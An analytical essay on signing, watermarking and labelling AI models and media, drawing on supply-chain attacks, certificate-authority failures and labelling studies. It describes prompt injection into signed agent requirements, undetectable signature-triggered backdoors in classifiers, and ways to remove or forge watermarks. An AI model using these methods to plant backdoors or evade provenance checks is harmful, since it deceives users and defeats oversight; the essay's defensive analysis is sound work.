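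A signature shows who approved a file, and people sometimes approve harmful files without knowing it. In 2020 hackers working for Russian intelligence reached customers of SolarWinds through its Orion software, which manages corporate networks. Their malware replaced a source file while SolarWinds was building an update. The company then signed the update as usual. As many as 18,000 customers installed it, and checking the signature did not help them because it was genuine.

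Meiklejohn and colleagues trace the creation of Sigstore to that attack, but a Sigstore signature on the same update would also have been valid. Nesbitt describes a similar case from December 2024, when attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python package for image recognition. Their first malicious releases came out of the project's own release process with valid signed evidence. They later uploaded a second batch with a stolen token and no such evidence. A gate that required signed evidence would have blocked only the second batch. The difference still helped investigators work out how each release had been published.

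AI agents can have the same problem when they pass instructions to one another. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested systems in which one model extracts a list of requirements from a task and signs it before other agents act on it. When the experimenters injected a malicious line before signing, the share of runs that ended in a violation rose from 11.1% to 63.9% with the open model gpt-oss-20b, and the signed list was corrupt in all of those violations. The paper recommends checking the list, or confirming where the requirements came from, before signing it.

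CoSAI advises signing models as early as possible. If a company signs a model only on the day of publication, an insider can alter the weights between the end of training and that day. Signing earlier leaves less time for this, but it doesn't help if the attacker is already inside the training process, as the SolarWinds hackers were inside the build process. With ordinary software, a second party can also check for tampering by building the program from the same source code and comparing the results. That check isn't available for AI because retraining doesn't reproduce a model's weights.

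The problem is worse with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier that no practical amount of testing will reveal. Their construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. The altered model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature from the trainer. A tester without the trainer's private key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual.

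Inspecting the weights might expose that first kind of backdoor, because the checking mechanism is part of the model. The same paper therefore gives a second construction, in which even someone with all the weights and the training data can't tell the backdoored model from a clean one. This shows that inspection won't always work, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of network and doesn't establish the same thing for large language models.

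Supporters reply that developers and outside evaluators can sign test results too. CoSAI allows claims that a model has a particular property, such as a certain benchmark score. An evaluator could sign a statement that the model with a certain hash refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests on a certain date. A gate could then require such a statement from an evaluator the customer trusts. This would address the difference between the tested and released versions of Meta's Maverick, at least for customers who can download the weights.

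*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) discusses zero-knowledge proofs for models whose weights are kept secret. These proofs let a developer show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data that went into it. In principle, a developer could prove a model's test score without showing the model to anyone. Balan and colleagues knew of no system that links such proofs from the raw data to a user's answer.

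Signed test results are worth having, because most dangerous models will probably not contain a cryptographic backdoor, and ordinary tests find ordinary faults. But signing a score only makes it harder to fake. It doesn't improve the test. Aguirre and Millet mention that developers might train a model on the test questions, and a signed score would look just as good if they did. More testing would be almost no help in finding the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

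A good record of training might help more. In the second construction, the trainer follows the published training procedure on the real data and cheats only in the choice of random numbers. Tan and colleagues' proposed list of training claims already includes a hash of the random seed. If the trainer had to take the seed from a public source it couldn't control, and could prove that it had used that seed, this trick would fail. Proving this is the difficult part, and an attacker could still poison the data.

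### Cost and secrecy

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge critics who think that signing models is premature or too expensive. Their measurements largely refute the objection about expense, because signing a model takes very little computation compared with training it. Almost all the time goes to hashing. On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30-gigabyte release of Llama 3.1 8B took about 1.5 seconds. The largest model they tried, Llama 3.1 405B, was almost 2.3 terabytes and took 32 minutes, of which the signing itself took less than a second. Saving a one-terabyte file on the same machine took 69 minutes, compared with 13 minutes to hash it.

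The other steps also take little computing time. Committing to a dataset of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each later proof took a tiny fraction of a second. Meiklejohn and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of entries if the data structure is on disk instead of in memory, but they had not shown this. In AIBoMGen's tests, writing and signing the bill of materials added about 0.4 seconds to each job, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Those tests used toy models on a single computer, so we can't infer much from them about a run on thousands of chips. The larger expense is likely to be staff time, because somebody has to keep the records in order, investigate quarantined files and deal with customers whose checks fail.

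Secrecy is a more serious worry for developers. Training data is among their most valuable assets, and publishing a list of it could invite lawsuits. Supporters answer that a developer can publish commitments instead of the data. According to Balan and colleagues, a good commitment is hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning the developer can't later open it to show different contents. A regulator could ask to see the data in private and check it against the commitment, while competitors would see only a string of characters.

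A publisher who suspects that a certain book is in the dataset could hash its own copy and look for a match among the bare hashes. To prevent this, Meiklejohn and colleagues mix a secret random number into each hash. They also place the documents in the tree in an order that outsiders can't predict.

Outsiders can then learn about a document only if the developer answers their question, and the developer may prefer not to. A law that relied on these proofs would have to specify who is entitled to an answer. Authors could reasonably ask about their own books, but if anyone could ask about anything, a competitor could submit millions of web pages and gradually copy the list.

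Public logs also reveal information, even when they contain only hashes. An entry shows which company signed a new file and when, which may be enough to alert a rival to a coming release. The OpenSSF format lets companies use a private Sigstore system instead, but outsiders can't read that log, so they again have to take the company's word.

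## What a missing label or a missing attestation tells the verifier

A relying party often has nothing to check because a picture has no label or a model has no signature. Supporters of labelling would usually accept the item, while supporters of signed evidence would count it as unproven. How sensible each reaction is depends on how many people use the system and who they are.

### A thousand images

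If 300 of 1,000 images are synthetic and 90% of those carry a label, the unlabelled images are 30 synthetic ones and 700 authentic ones. An unlabelled image then has about a 4% chance (30 in 730) of being synthetic. Without any labels the chance would be 30%, so for ordinary pictures a missing label is good evidence of authenticity.

A missing label gives no reassurance about pictures from people who want to deceive. Suppose 20 of the 300 synthetic images come from deceivers, who never label anything, so all 20 are among the 30 synthetic images without a label. Deceptive images made up 2% of the original thousand, but they make up 2.7% of the unlabelled pictures, because labelling set aside 270 harmless pictures and no deceptive ones. A viewer who sees no label therefore has no reason to be less wary of deception.

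Now suppose that cameras sign authentic photographs instead, but only 5% of them, or 35 of the 700, carry a signature. The unsigned images are then 665 authentic and 300 synthetic, so an unsigned image is synthetic about 31% of the time, barely above the starting 30%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes content credentials as evidence when present and "silent when absent", which is about right at this level of use. It would be wrong if 95% of authentic photographs had a signature, because an unsigned image would then be synthetic about 90% of the time.

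In general, let p be the share of images that are synthetic. Let c be the coverage, meaning the share of synthetic images with a label or the share of authentic images with an attestation. The chance that an image is synthetic is:

- with no label: p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)
- with no attestation: p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

With p at 30%, the formulas give these results:

| Coverage | Chance that an unlabelled image is synthetic | Chance that an unattested image is synthetic |
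|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 31% |
| 50% | 18% | 46% |
| 90% | 4% | 81% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 98% |

Both designs are nearly useless at 5% adoption and informative at 90%, but they need different people to cooperate. Labels work only if the makers of synthetic images apply them, and some of those makers are deceivers. A deceiver who leaves off the label moves a picture from a group known to be synthetic into one that is 96% authentic. Attestations work even if only honest people take part. A deceiver gains nothing by leaving one off, because the picture then joins the less trusted group.

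At low coverage, the deceiver also loses little by leaving a picture unsigned. A newspaper that refused every unsigned picture would turn away 95% of authentic photographs, so it will probably accept unsigned ones and look for other evidence.

### How often labels reach the viewer

Measured coverage is well below 90%. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested 50 widely used image generators and found a machine-readable mark in the output of 19, or 38%. Nine added a visible mark, but five of those let users remove it, for example by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. Companies that ran their own models did best, with eight out of ten adding a machine-readable mark. Many apps built on other companies' models had none, even when the model's maker offered a watermark.

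Companies have a commercial reason not to watermark their models' output. *AI Watermarking* (2026) cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if it did so.

By September 2026 the EU and California had made marking compulsory, and the larger tools had mostly adopted it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 pictures and videos with ten popular generators and found machine-readable signals in 15 of them. They posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram had labelled 14 of 17 and X only 7 of 17.

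Earlier tests had worse results. In October 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. When it repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram's much higher score in September may reflect a real improvement, but the March and September tests used different generators, and the September test was small.

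Results also vary with the pairing of generator and platform. In March, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026). In September, YouTube did not label the only OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded.

In all these tests, the uploader left in place any marks the generator had added. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts by other people and examined 500 by hand. Among posts found with search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes, 14 of which (33%) carried the platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed some of the most convincing fakes.

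Labels were noticeably more common on posts found through words such as "aigenerated". People who announce that they used AI are presumably also more willing to label it, so this difference is consistent with deceivers avoiding labels. It doesn't prove that they do, because platforms may also use such words to detect synthetic posts.

If 30% of images are synthetic and 61% of those are labelled, an unlabelled image has a 14% chance of being synthetic. If 33% are labelled, the chance is 22%. Both figures are below 30%, but few people would want to rely on a missing label to show that an image is real during an election.

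Someone who doubts a picture can also check it for a hidden mark, if a detector exists. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers and found no public detector at seven of them, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Only one of the detectors they did find recognised all the images from its own company's generator. A journalist who gets no result therefore can't tell whether the picture has no mark or the detector missed it.

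All of these audits took place before 2 December 2026, when the EU's extension for existing systems ended, so coverage may have improved since.

### Removing and forging watermarks

For images, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists SynthID's watermark as more than 99% robust to common edits. It also concludes that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker with full access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access.

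Text watermarks are weaker even when nobody attacks them. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, ran the public version of SynthID's text watermark on two open models. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their detector caught 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. It did little better than chance on code. The trained detector that comes with the public version may do better than the simple one they used.

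According to the research that Nemecek and colleagues review, a text watermark usually remains detectable after light editing, but paraphrasing with a second model weakens it substantially and translation removes it. A deceiver can paraphrase or translate the text with a free model. People also want tools made to remove watermarks. Within a week of Anthropic announcing that it would watermark Claude's text, a program that claimed to remove the mark had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

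A theoretical result suggests that better engineering will not fully solve this. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved that an attacker can remove any watermark under two conditions. The attacker must be able to judge whether an altered output is as good as the original, and to make random changes that often preserve quality and can, over many steps, lead from one good answer to any other. The attacker keeps making changes and undoes any that lower the quality, until the text has almost nothing to do with what the model wrote and the watermark is gone. This requires neither the secret key nor knowledge of how the watermark works.

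Critics have questioned whether the two conditions hold in practice. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), by Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues, tested them on text. Even after hundreds of edits, every text kept traces of the original, and the best automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of attempts, or 10% when people checked that the result was still good. Nemecek and colleagues add that the theorem rules out a permanent watermark but doesn't show that removing one is easy.

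The criticism is fair, but it only slightly strengthens the case for labels. Instead of using this slow method, a deceiver can often succeed by paraphrasing, or can use a generator that adds no watermark.

Forgery is the opposite problem, where something carries a label it shouldn't have. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed that an attacker could learn enough from a watermarked model's answers to imitate its mark. For under $50, an attacker could forge or remove leading text watermarks of the time, with an average success rate above 80%. A forged watermark could make a genuine witness statement look machine-written. Nemecek and colleagues mention designs that would let anyone check a watermark without being able to forge it.

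Honest use can also produce a misleading mark. Anthropic acknowledges that if someone writes an essay and asks Claude to tidy it up, the result may carry the watermark. Nobody outside the company yet knows how often that happens.

### What people infer from a missing label

Psychologists have measured how people react when only some false headlines carry warnings. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For a second group, half of the false headlines carried a note that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the note lowered a headline's accuracy rating by about 0.03. That second group also rated headlines without a note, whether true or false, about 0.01 higher than the first group did. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, about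 a fifth said it meant fact-checkers had verified the headline.

A second experiment, with 1,568 social media users, used a bolder warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. People in the group without stamps would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. In the group with stamps, this fell to 16.1% for stamped false headlines but rose to 36.2% for unstamped ones.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the inference is "actually perfectly rational". Suppose a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true and that fact-checkers examine half of them without error. Out of 100 headlines, 25 get a warning, and the remaining 75 include all 50 true ones, so the chance that a headline without a warning is true rises from 50% to 67%.

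If the fact-checkers also mark the 25 true headlines they have examined, the unmarked pile contains 25 true and 25 false ones, so an unmarked headline again has a 50% chance of being true. Pennycook and colleagues also tested this in their second experiment, where a third group saw "TRUE" stamped on most of the true headlines. These positive attestations removed the advantage that the negative labels had given unstamped headlines, and people were slightly less willing to share them than in the group without stamps.

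Newer experiments have looked for the same effect with AI labels. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of which contained AI-made or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of those six carried a label. The label reduced, by about 0.27 standard deviations, people's belief that the event shown had really happened. Seeing some labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. For unlabelled AI images alone, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

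People in this study may even have reacted too little to a missing label. Half of the 12 images were authentic, compared with six of the nine without a label, or 67%. A careful viewer who knew how the labels worked could have raised their estimate that an unlabeled image was authentic by 17 percentage points. Participants raised their ratings by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. However, they could not have known how many labels were missing, and a rating isn't quite the same as a probability.

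Other studies differ on how large the effect is. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in all, in which partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall change for unlabelled synthetic images. Labels on other content made an unlabelled image seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general, and the two effects apparently cancelled out. On balance, a missing label probably makes people slightly more trusting, but this effect is much smaller than the direct effect of a label.

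A larger problem may be that people treat an AI label as a verdict on the accompanying claim. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about posts that combined true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also reduced belief in true claims with labelled AI images and increased belief in false claims with human-made images. An old photograph of a real flood, passed off as this morning's, needs no AI label, so readers would be more likely to believe the false claim. Lin and Zhang likewise found, in an experiment with 433 participants, that disclosing the use of AI made correct information in science posts less credible.

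Labels may do little to change how persuasive a written argument is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave policy messages to 1,601 Americans and found them equally persuasive with an AI label, a human label or no label.

### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when a buyer should treat a seller's silence as an admission. Their argument also applies to someone who asks an AI developer for proof and gets none. Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, each can prove its score for free, and customers pay more for safer models. If nobody publishes a score, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the silent developers score below 50 and assume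 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst developers have nothing to gain by publishing. Customers can then safely assume the worst about any developer that stays silent, and no law is needed to make developers publish.

This works only if each developer knows its own score. AI companies know a great deal about their models, but not everything. A poisoned dataset or a dishonest employee could have introduced a hidden backdoor without the company's knowledge, and the company's silence would then tell the verifier nothing about whether the backdoor exists.

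Proof also has to be cheap. Suppose proving a score costs the equivalent of 10 points of safety. If everyone below 20 stays silent, customers value a silent developer at 10. A developer that scores 18 would have 8 left after paying for the proof, so it does better by staying silent. The process therefore stops at 20, and a fifth of developers stay silent. Signing a file costs almost nothing, so proof is cheap for claims about which weights are running. Thorough safety tests are expensive, and a small company that can't afford them will look the same as one that would fail them.

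A missing attestation is a poor guide to wrongdoing if the proof would also reveal something else of value. A company with legal training data might still refuse to show it, to keep it from competitors or to avoid lawsuits, so its refusal would be weak evidence that it had used pirated books. Cryptographic commitments reduce this problem by letting a company prove one fact about its data at a time. As developers adopt them, secrecy will become a weaker excuse for not providing proof.

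Customers must also know that the developer could have produced the proof. In 1985, the economist Ronald Dye studied what happens when they don't. Suppose half of the developers have no way to prove their scores, perhaps because no suitable test exists for their kind of model. Customers can't tell these developers from those that are withholding a score, so they value every silent developer at the average for the whole silent group. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that average is about 41, so every developer that could prove a score below 41 keeps quiet. Silence still lowers a developer's standing, but a developer with a score of 5 is now valued as if it had scored about 41.

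Doubt about what a missing signature means is the main obstacle for AI at present. Maven Central, the Java package repository, requires signatures, so an unsigned package there would be an obvious warning sign. On Hugging Face, an unsigned model is normal because few publishers sign.

The argument also assumes that nobody can fake a proof, and that customers notice when one is missing and agree on what counts as better. Some customers want a model that refuses fewer requests and might see a low safety score as an advantage. Most readers of the untagged headlines in Pennycook's first experiment did not conclude that fact-checkers had approved them, so ordinary people may also conclude little from a missing proof. A regulator or a large cloud provider, however, can write a rule for missing proofs and apply it every time.

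Even attentive customers can misread missing evidence. When Anthropic introduced Claude's text watermark, it assured users that the quality of the writing would not suffer. But it released no matching samples with and without the watermark, and users couldn't turn it off to compare. Nemecek and colleagues argue that such samples would have been easy to produce and that users without them had good reason to assume the worst. Many users did assume the worst, and the business press reported that some cancelled their subscriptions.

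Yet the watermark may well have had little effect on the quality of Claude's output. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version on open models and found that it affected prose no more than a change of random seed did. It reduced the share of correct computer programs by about 3 percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. They did not test Claude, but if Claude behaves similarly, Anthropic had a favourable result that it could have proved with little effort and didn't. That should not happen if the 1981 argument describes AI companies well.

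A relying party can make missing evidence more informative by removing the innocent explanations for its absence. For frontier models, a regulator could specify one piece of evidence that every developer can produce, such as a signed hash of the tested weights, and refuse any model that lacks it after a set date. The regulator could also pay for tests that small companies can't afford and receive sensitive evidence in private. In the years after the DigiNotar hack, browser makers similarly began to refuse website certificates that came without proof of public logging.

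## DigiNotar and other failures of the certifier

Before an intruder hacked the certificate authority (CA) DigiNotar in 2011, browsers worldwide accepted its certificates, and Dutch government services such as vehicle registration depended on them. An AI evaluator that signed test reports for many developers would be in a similar position. If a hacker could use the evaluator's signing key, every cloud provider that required its signature would accept whatever the hacker signed.

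### Five weeks inside the network

The security company Fox-IT investigated the hack, first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch government. Its final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the break-in to 17 June 2011. The intruder got in through two public web servers that ran outdated software with known security holes, and moved into the office network the same day. On 1 July the intruder reached the secure network, where eight servers issued DigiNotar's certificates. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), adds that one username and a weak password opened all of these servers.

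DigiNotar took more care with the signing keys. It kept them in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without letting the unencrypted keys out, in a room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN. But the intruder could use a key without removing it, because once an employee's smartcard had activated the key, software on the hacked servers could sign with it. Some keys were always active because the servers used them to sign new lists of revoked certificates automatically. The investigators could rule out misuse for only one group of keys, used for card payments in shops, because the smartcard for those had reportedly stayed in a vault the whole time.

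The intruder made the first rogue certificate on 10 July, in the name of all Google's websites. Fox-IT eventually counted 531, in the names of Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the CIA and others. DigiNotar's automatic check of new certificates against its office records had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it found certificates that nobody had ordered. They revoked the rogue certificates they could find, in three batches, and hired an outside security firm. By the end of July they believed they had contained the problem.

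They had missed a Google certificate, which an attacker began to use on a huge scale in Iran on 4 August. The attacker probably planted false entries in the directories that computers use to look up a website's address, so people who tried to open Gmail reached a fake site. Most browsers accepted the site's DigiNotar certificate, so the attacker could capture passwords and read people's email.

By 29 August, when DigiNotar revoked the certificate, browsers at 298,140 internet addresses had checked with its server whether the certificate was valid. This is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since several people may share an address and some old browsers never made this check. About 95% of the checks came from Iran. Most of the rest seem to have come from services such as Tor, which hide a user's location.

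### "Good" as the answer for unknown certificates

A browser that checks a certificate sends the serial number to the CA's status server. DigiNotar's server returned "revoked" if the number was on its list of revoked certificates and normally "good" if it wasn't. Prins explains that this was standard behaviour even for numbers the CA had no record of. The Google certificate was missing from DigiNotar's records, so staff couldn't find and revoke it, and the server returned "good" 654,313 times.

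That is about 25,000 requests a day for a certificate that DigiNotar did not know existed. Anyone who had compared the incoming requests with the list of issued certificates would have noticed the attack early in August. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that other CAs make this comparison.

On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar reversed the rule. The server now answered "revoked" for every serial number that did not appear in the office records. DigiNotar had little choice, because revoking a certificate requires its serial number, and the logs showed only the name on each certificate, not the number. For 198 of the 531 rogue certificates, the investigators had only a name. The server therefore relied on a list of good certificates, much as Marcus Ranum had recommended in 2005. The reversal didn't help people who relied on the published lists of revoked certificates. As Frantzen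 (2011) pointed out in *DigiNotar audit*, they now had to ask the server instead.

Since 2013, industry rules have forbidden CAs to answer "good" for a certificate they never issued. A registry of AI models could still make the same mistake. A cloud provider might ask whether an evaluator has withdrawn its report on a certain weights file when the registry has no entry for that file. The answer "not withdrawn" would be true, but the provider needs to know that no report exists.

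### Clean logs on hacked servers

DigiNotar stored the logs of its eight certificate-issuing servers on the servers themselves, which the intruder fully controlled. Investigators could treat suspicious entries as hints but could not conclude anything from their absence. On 2 July, logging stopped for eight hours on the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government, presumably because the intruder had switched it off.

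The software on that server signed its log entries in blocks so that any later change would show, and the blocks in the rest of the log passed the check. Yet the investigators found two serial numbers on the server that matched no known certificate. They might have come from a software fault or from two rogue government certificates. Hoogstraaten and colleagues also describe how an intruder could have left no trace by copying the database and logs, signing some certificates, and then restoring the copies.

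DigiNotar could have sent its logs to a separate computer through a one-way connection. The maker of its hardware security module recommended storing the module's logs separately, but DigiNotar hadn't set this up, and the logs disappeared whenever someone switched the module off.

An AI developer that keeps its training records on the cluster where it trains its models has the same weakness, even if it is honest. After a break-in, it couldn't show a regulator that its records were accurate. Public logging protects records better than a separate computer does because outsiders hold copies.

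### Rogue certificates that looked genuine

When DigiNotar finally learned of the Google certificate, it had no record to mark as revoked, so staff made another certificate with the same serial number and revoked that one. Fox-IT concluded that an intruder could probably also have used the software to make a rogue certificate with the same name, dates and serial number as a genuine one, differing only in its public key. Even after 1 September, the status server would have returned "good" for such a copy, because it checked only the serial number. Checking a list of hashes of whole certificates would have distinguished the two, but browsers had no way to request that check.

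Nobody could therefore tell DigiNotar's good certificates from its bad ones. The databases on its servers held about 124,000 certificates, including expired and test certificates. The known rogue certificates amounted to less than half a percent of that number, but browser makers had to stop trusting all DigiNotar certificates. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September and took over the company's operations. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

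DigiNotar's certificates were trusted for longer where withdrawing trust would have done the most damage. Its government certificates stayed valid until 28 September, which gave agencies time to find other suppliers. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request. The tax administration took extra precautions and kept some DigiNotar certificates after most others had gone in November.

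Cloud providers would probably hesitate in the same way to reject a laboratory's signature if that laboratory alone had signed the safety tests for most frontier models, because they would have to switch those models off. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring reports from two independent evaluators. A hacker would then have to break into both, and a provider could stop accepting one evaluator's signature without losing every model.

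### How Chrome exposed the attack

On 28 July, a week before the mass attack began, DigiNotar found evidence that someone in Iran was checking a rogue certificate, but it did not warn the public. Frantzen (2011), in *DigiNotar breach*, notes that an external auditor had missed the Google certificate and pages on DigiNotar's website that hackers had defaced, apparently as early as 2009.

The attack came to light because Google had given Chrome a list of the keys allowed to sign certificates for Google's sites, a technique called key pinning. DigiNotar's keys were not on the list, so Chrome showed a warning where a browser without such a list would have accepted the certificate. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user reported the warning on a Google support forum, and by the next day browser makers knew about the certificate.

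DigiNotar's public statements after that were unreliable. On 30 August it told customers that browser warnings about its certificates were wrong in 99.9% of cases. It also said that the intruder had misused only one of its CAs, but a list released five days later showed six.

Pinning is a strict default rule for a small number of websites. Google could apply it easily because it ran both the sites and the browser. A later standard let any website send browsers its own list of permitted keys. But an owner who lost those keys could lock out every visitor, and Chrome dropped the standard. Pinning is better suited to AI models than to websites in general. A cloud provider that hosts models from five developers could store their five public keys and ignore a certificate for any other key, even if a trusted CA had signed it.

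### Revocation and missing answers

Revocation is a negative label in a system of positive attestations. A certificate counts as valid until someone revokes it, and the browser has to learn of the revocation. An attacker who can intercept a connection can also block the browser's request to the status server. Most browsers opened the page anyway if they got no response. In 2012 Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome's security, compared this kind of check to a seat belt that snaps in a crash.

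Browser makers had reasons to accept a certificate when its status server didn't respond. These servers sometimes fail, and many hotel networks block them until a guest logs in. If browsers had refused to load a site whenever they got no response, a fault at one CA could have made thousands of sites unreachable. The checks also revealed to the CA which sites people visited. In 2012, Chrome therefore stopped checking most certificates with status servers and began to receive a short list of important revocations from Google instead.

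Another CA, Comodo, had been hacked earlier, in March 2011. An intruder used the account of a Comodo partner to obtain nine certificates for sites including Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo noticed within hours and revoked them. Browser makers still sent out software updates to block those nine certificates, because they couldn't count on the revocations reaching users. Comodo survived, largely because it knew exactly which certificates to block. The same person may have been behind both hacks. Prins reports that a script on a DigiNotar server contained a Persian phrase that had also appeared in the Comodo case.

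Certificates that expire quickly solve much of the problem, because a certificate that nobody renews stops working without the CA having to warn anyone. The rogue Google certificate, issued on 10 July 2011, was valid for two years. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, now offers certificates that last about six days. If browsers had accepted only six-day certificates in 2011, the rogue one would have expired by 16 July, almost three weeks before the mass attack. In 2025 CAs and browser makers agreed to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates in stages, to 200 days from March 2026 and 47 days from March 2029.

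Short certificate lifetimes help more against a stolen website key than against a hacked CA, because an intruder who controls the issuing software may be able to choose the dates. In July 2011 the DigiNotar intruder could have signed six-day certificates that started in August, and browsers could not have told when the CA had really made them.

Test reports on AI models could expire as well. If reports were valid for 30 days, an evaluator that found a mistake in a test could decline to renew the report. Cloud providers would then stop hosting the model without having to look for a revocation notice. But if an evaluator's systems were down for a month, every model it had tested would come off the market, including the safe ones.

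### Flame and the forged Microsoft signature

DigiNotar and Comodo failed because somebody broke in or misused an account. The makers of Flame instead exploited weak mathematics. Researchers discovered this spyware in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread through office networks by posing as a Windows update, and Windows accepted it because it had a valid signature that led back to Microsoft.

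Microsoft ran an automatic service that gave business customers certificates for managing software licences. A CA signs the hash of a certificate, so its signature is also valid on any other certificate with the same hash. This service still used an old hash function called MD5. Flame's makers prepared an ordinary licence certificate that the service would sign and a second certificate, with the same MD5 hash, that could approve software for Windows. They obtained a signature on the first and copied it to the second. To make the hashes match, they had to predict the serial number and the time that the service would insert.

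Microsoft had plenty of warning about MD5 before February 2010, the date of Flame's certificate. Researchers had shown in 2004 how to find two inputs with the same MD5 hash, and in 2008 another team used the method to create a fake CA certificate. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished version of the attack. In June 2012 Microsoft released an emergency update that made Windows distrust three of Microsoft's own certificates.

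Attacks like this one help whoever prepares the files. An outsider can't use them to match a hash that an honest developer has already published. But a dishonest developer writes its own records, so if its hash function had this weakness, it could prepare two versions of a training record with the same hash, log one and later show a regulator the other. Nobody has published such an attack on SHA-256, the hash function that most signing systems use.

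### The findings of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 are also in the mathematics. According to their statement, the flaws have always existed, so they can affect a CA that has never been hacked. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the White House cyber office (ONCD) and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, had confirmed that discoveries by AI companies affect some cryptography in use. Like the companies, they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

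Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA had told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. Outsiders have tried to work out from this advice which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already called for larger curves and long RSA keys. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of these curves, was broken. Cryptographers can call a scheme broken long before anyone can attack it in practice.

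This evidence is suggestive, not conclusive, but the answer matters for AI because Sigstore uses P-256 by default. If a forger could work out a private key from the matching public key, they could sign a model in its developer's name without breaking into anything. Revoking the key wouldn't help, because its replacement would have the same weakness.

The public currently has to take these findings on trust, unlike the attack Anthropic published in July on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that this attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and check that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages. If the new weaknesses allow real forgeries, the companies could demonstrate them without explaining the method. An outsider could create a test key, choose a message and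 ask the companies for a signature. A partial weakness, which only reduces the computation an attack needs, would be harder to demonstrate.

The official advice is to move to the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, these rely on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. NIST (2026) also said on 3 December that it was confident in them. Soghoian notes, however, that NIST's assurance appears to concern Anthropic's published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards, and not the undisclosed findings. The NSA's behaviour is somewhat better evidence that the standards are sound, because it is urging operators of the most sensitive US networks to adopt them quickly, which would be strange if it knew of a serious flaw.

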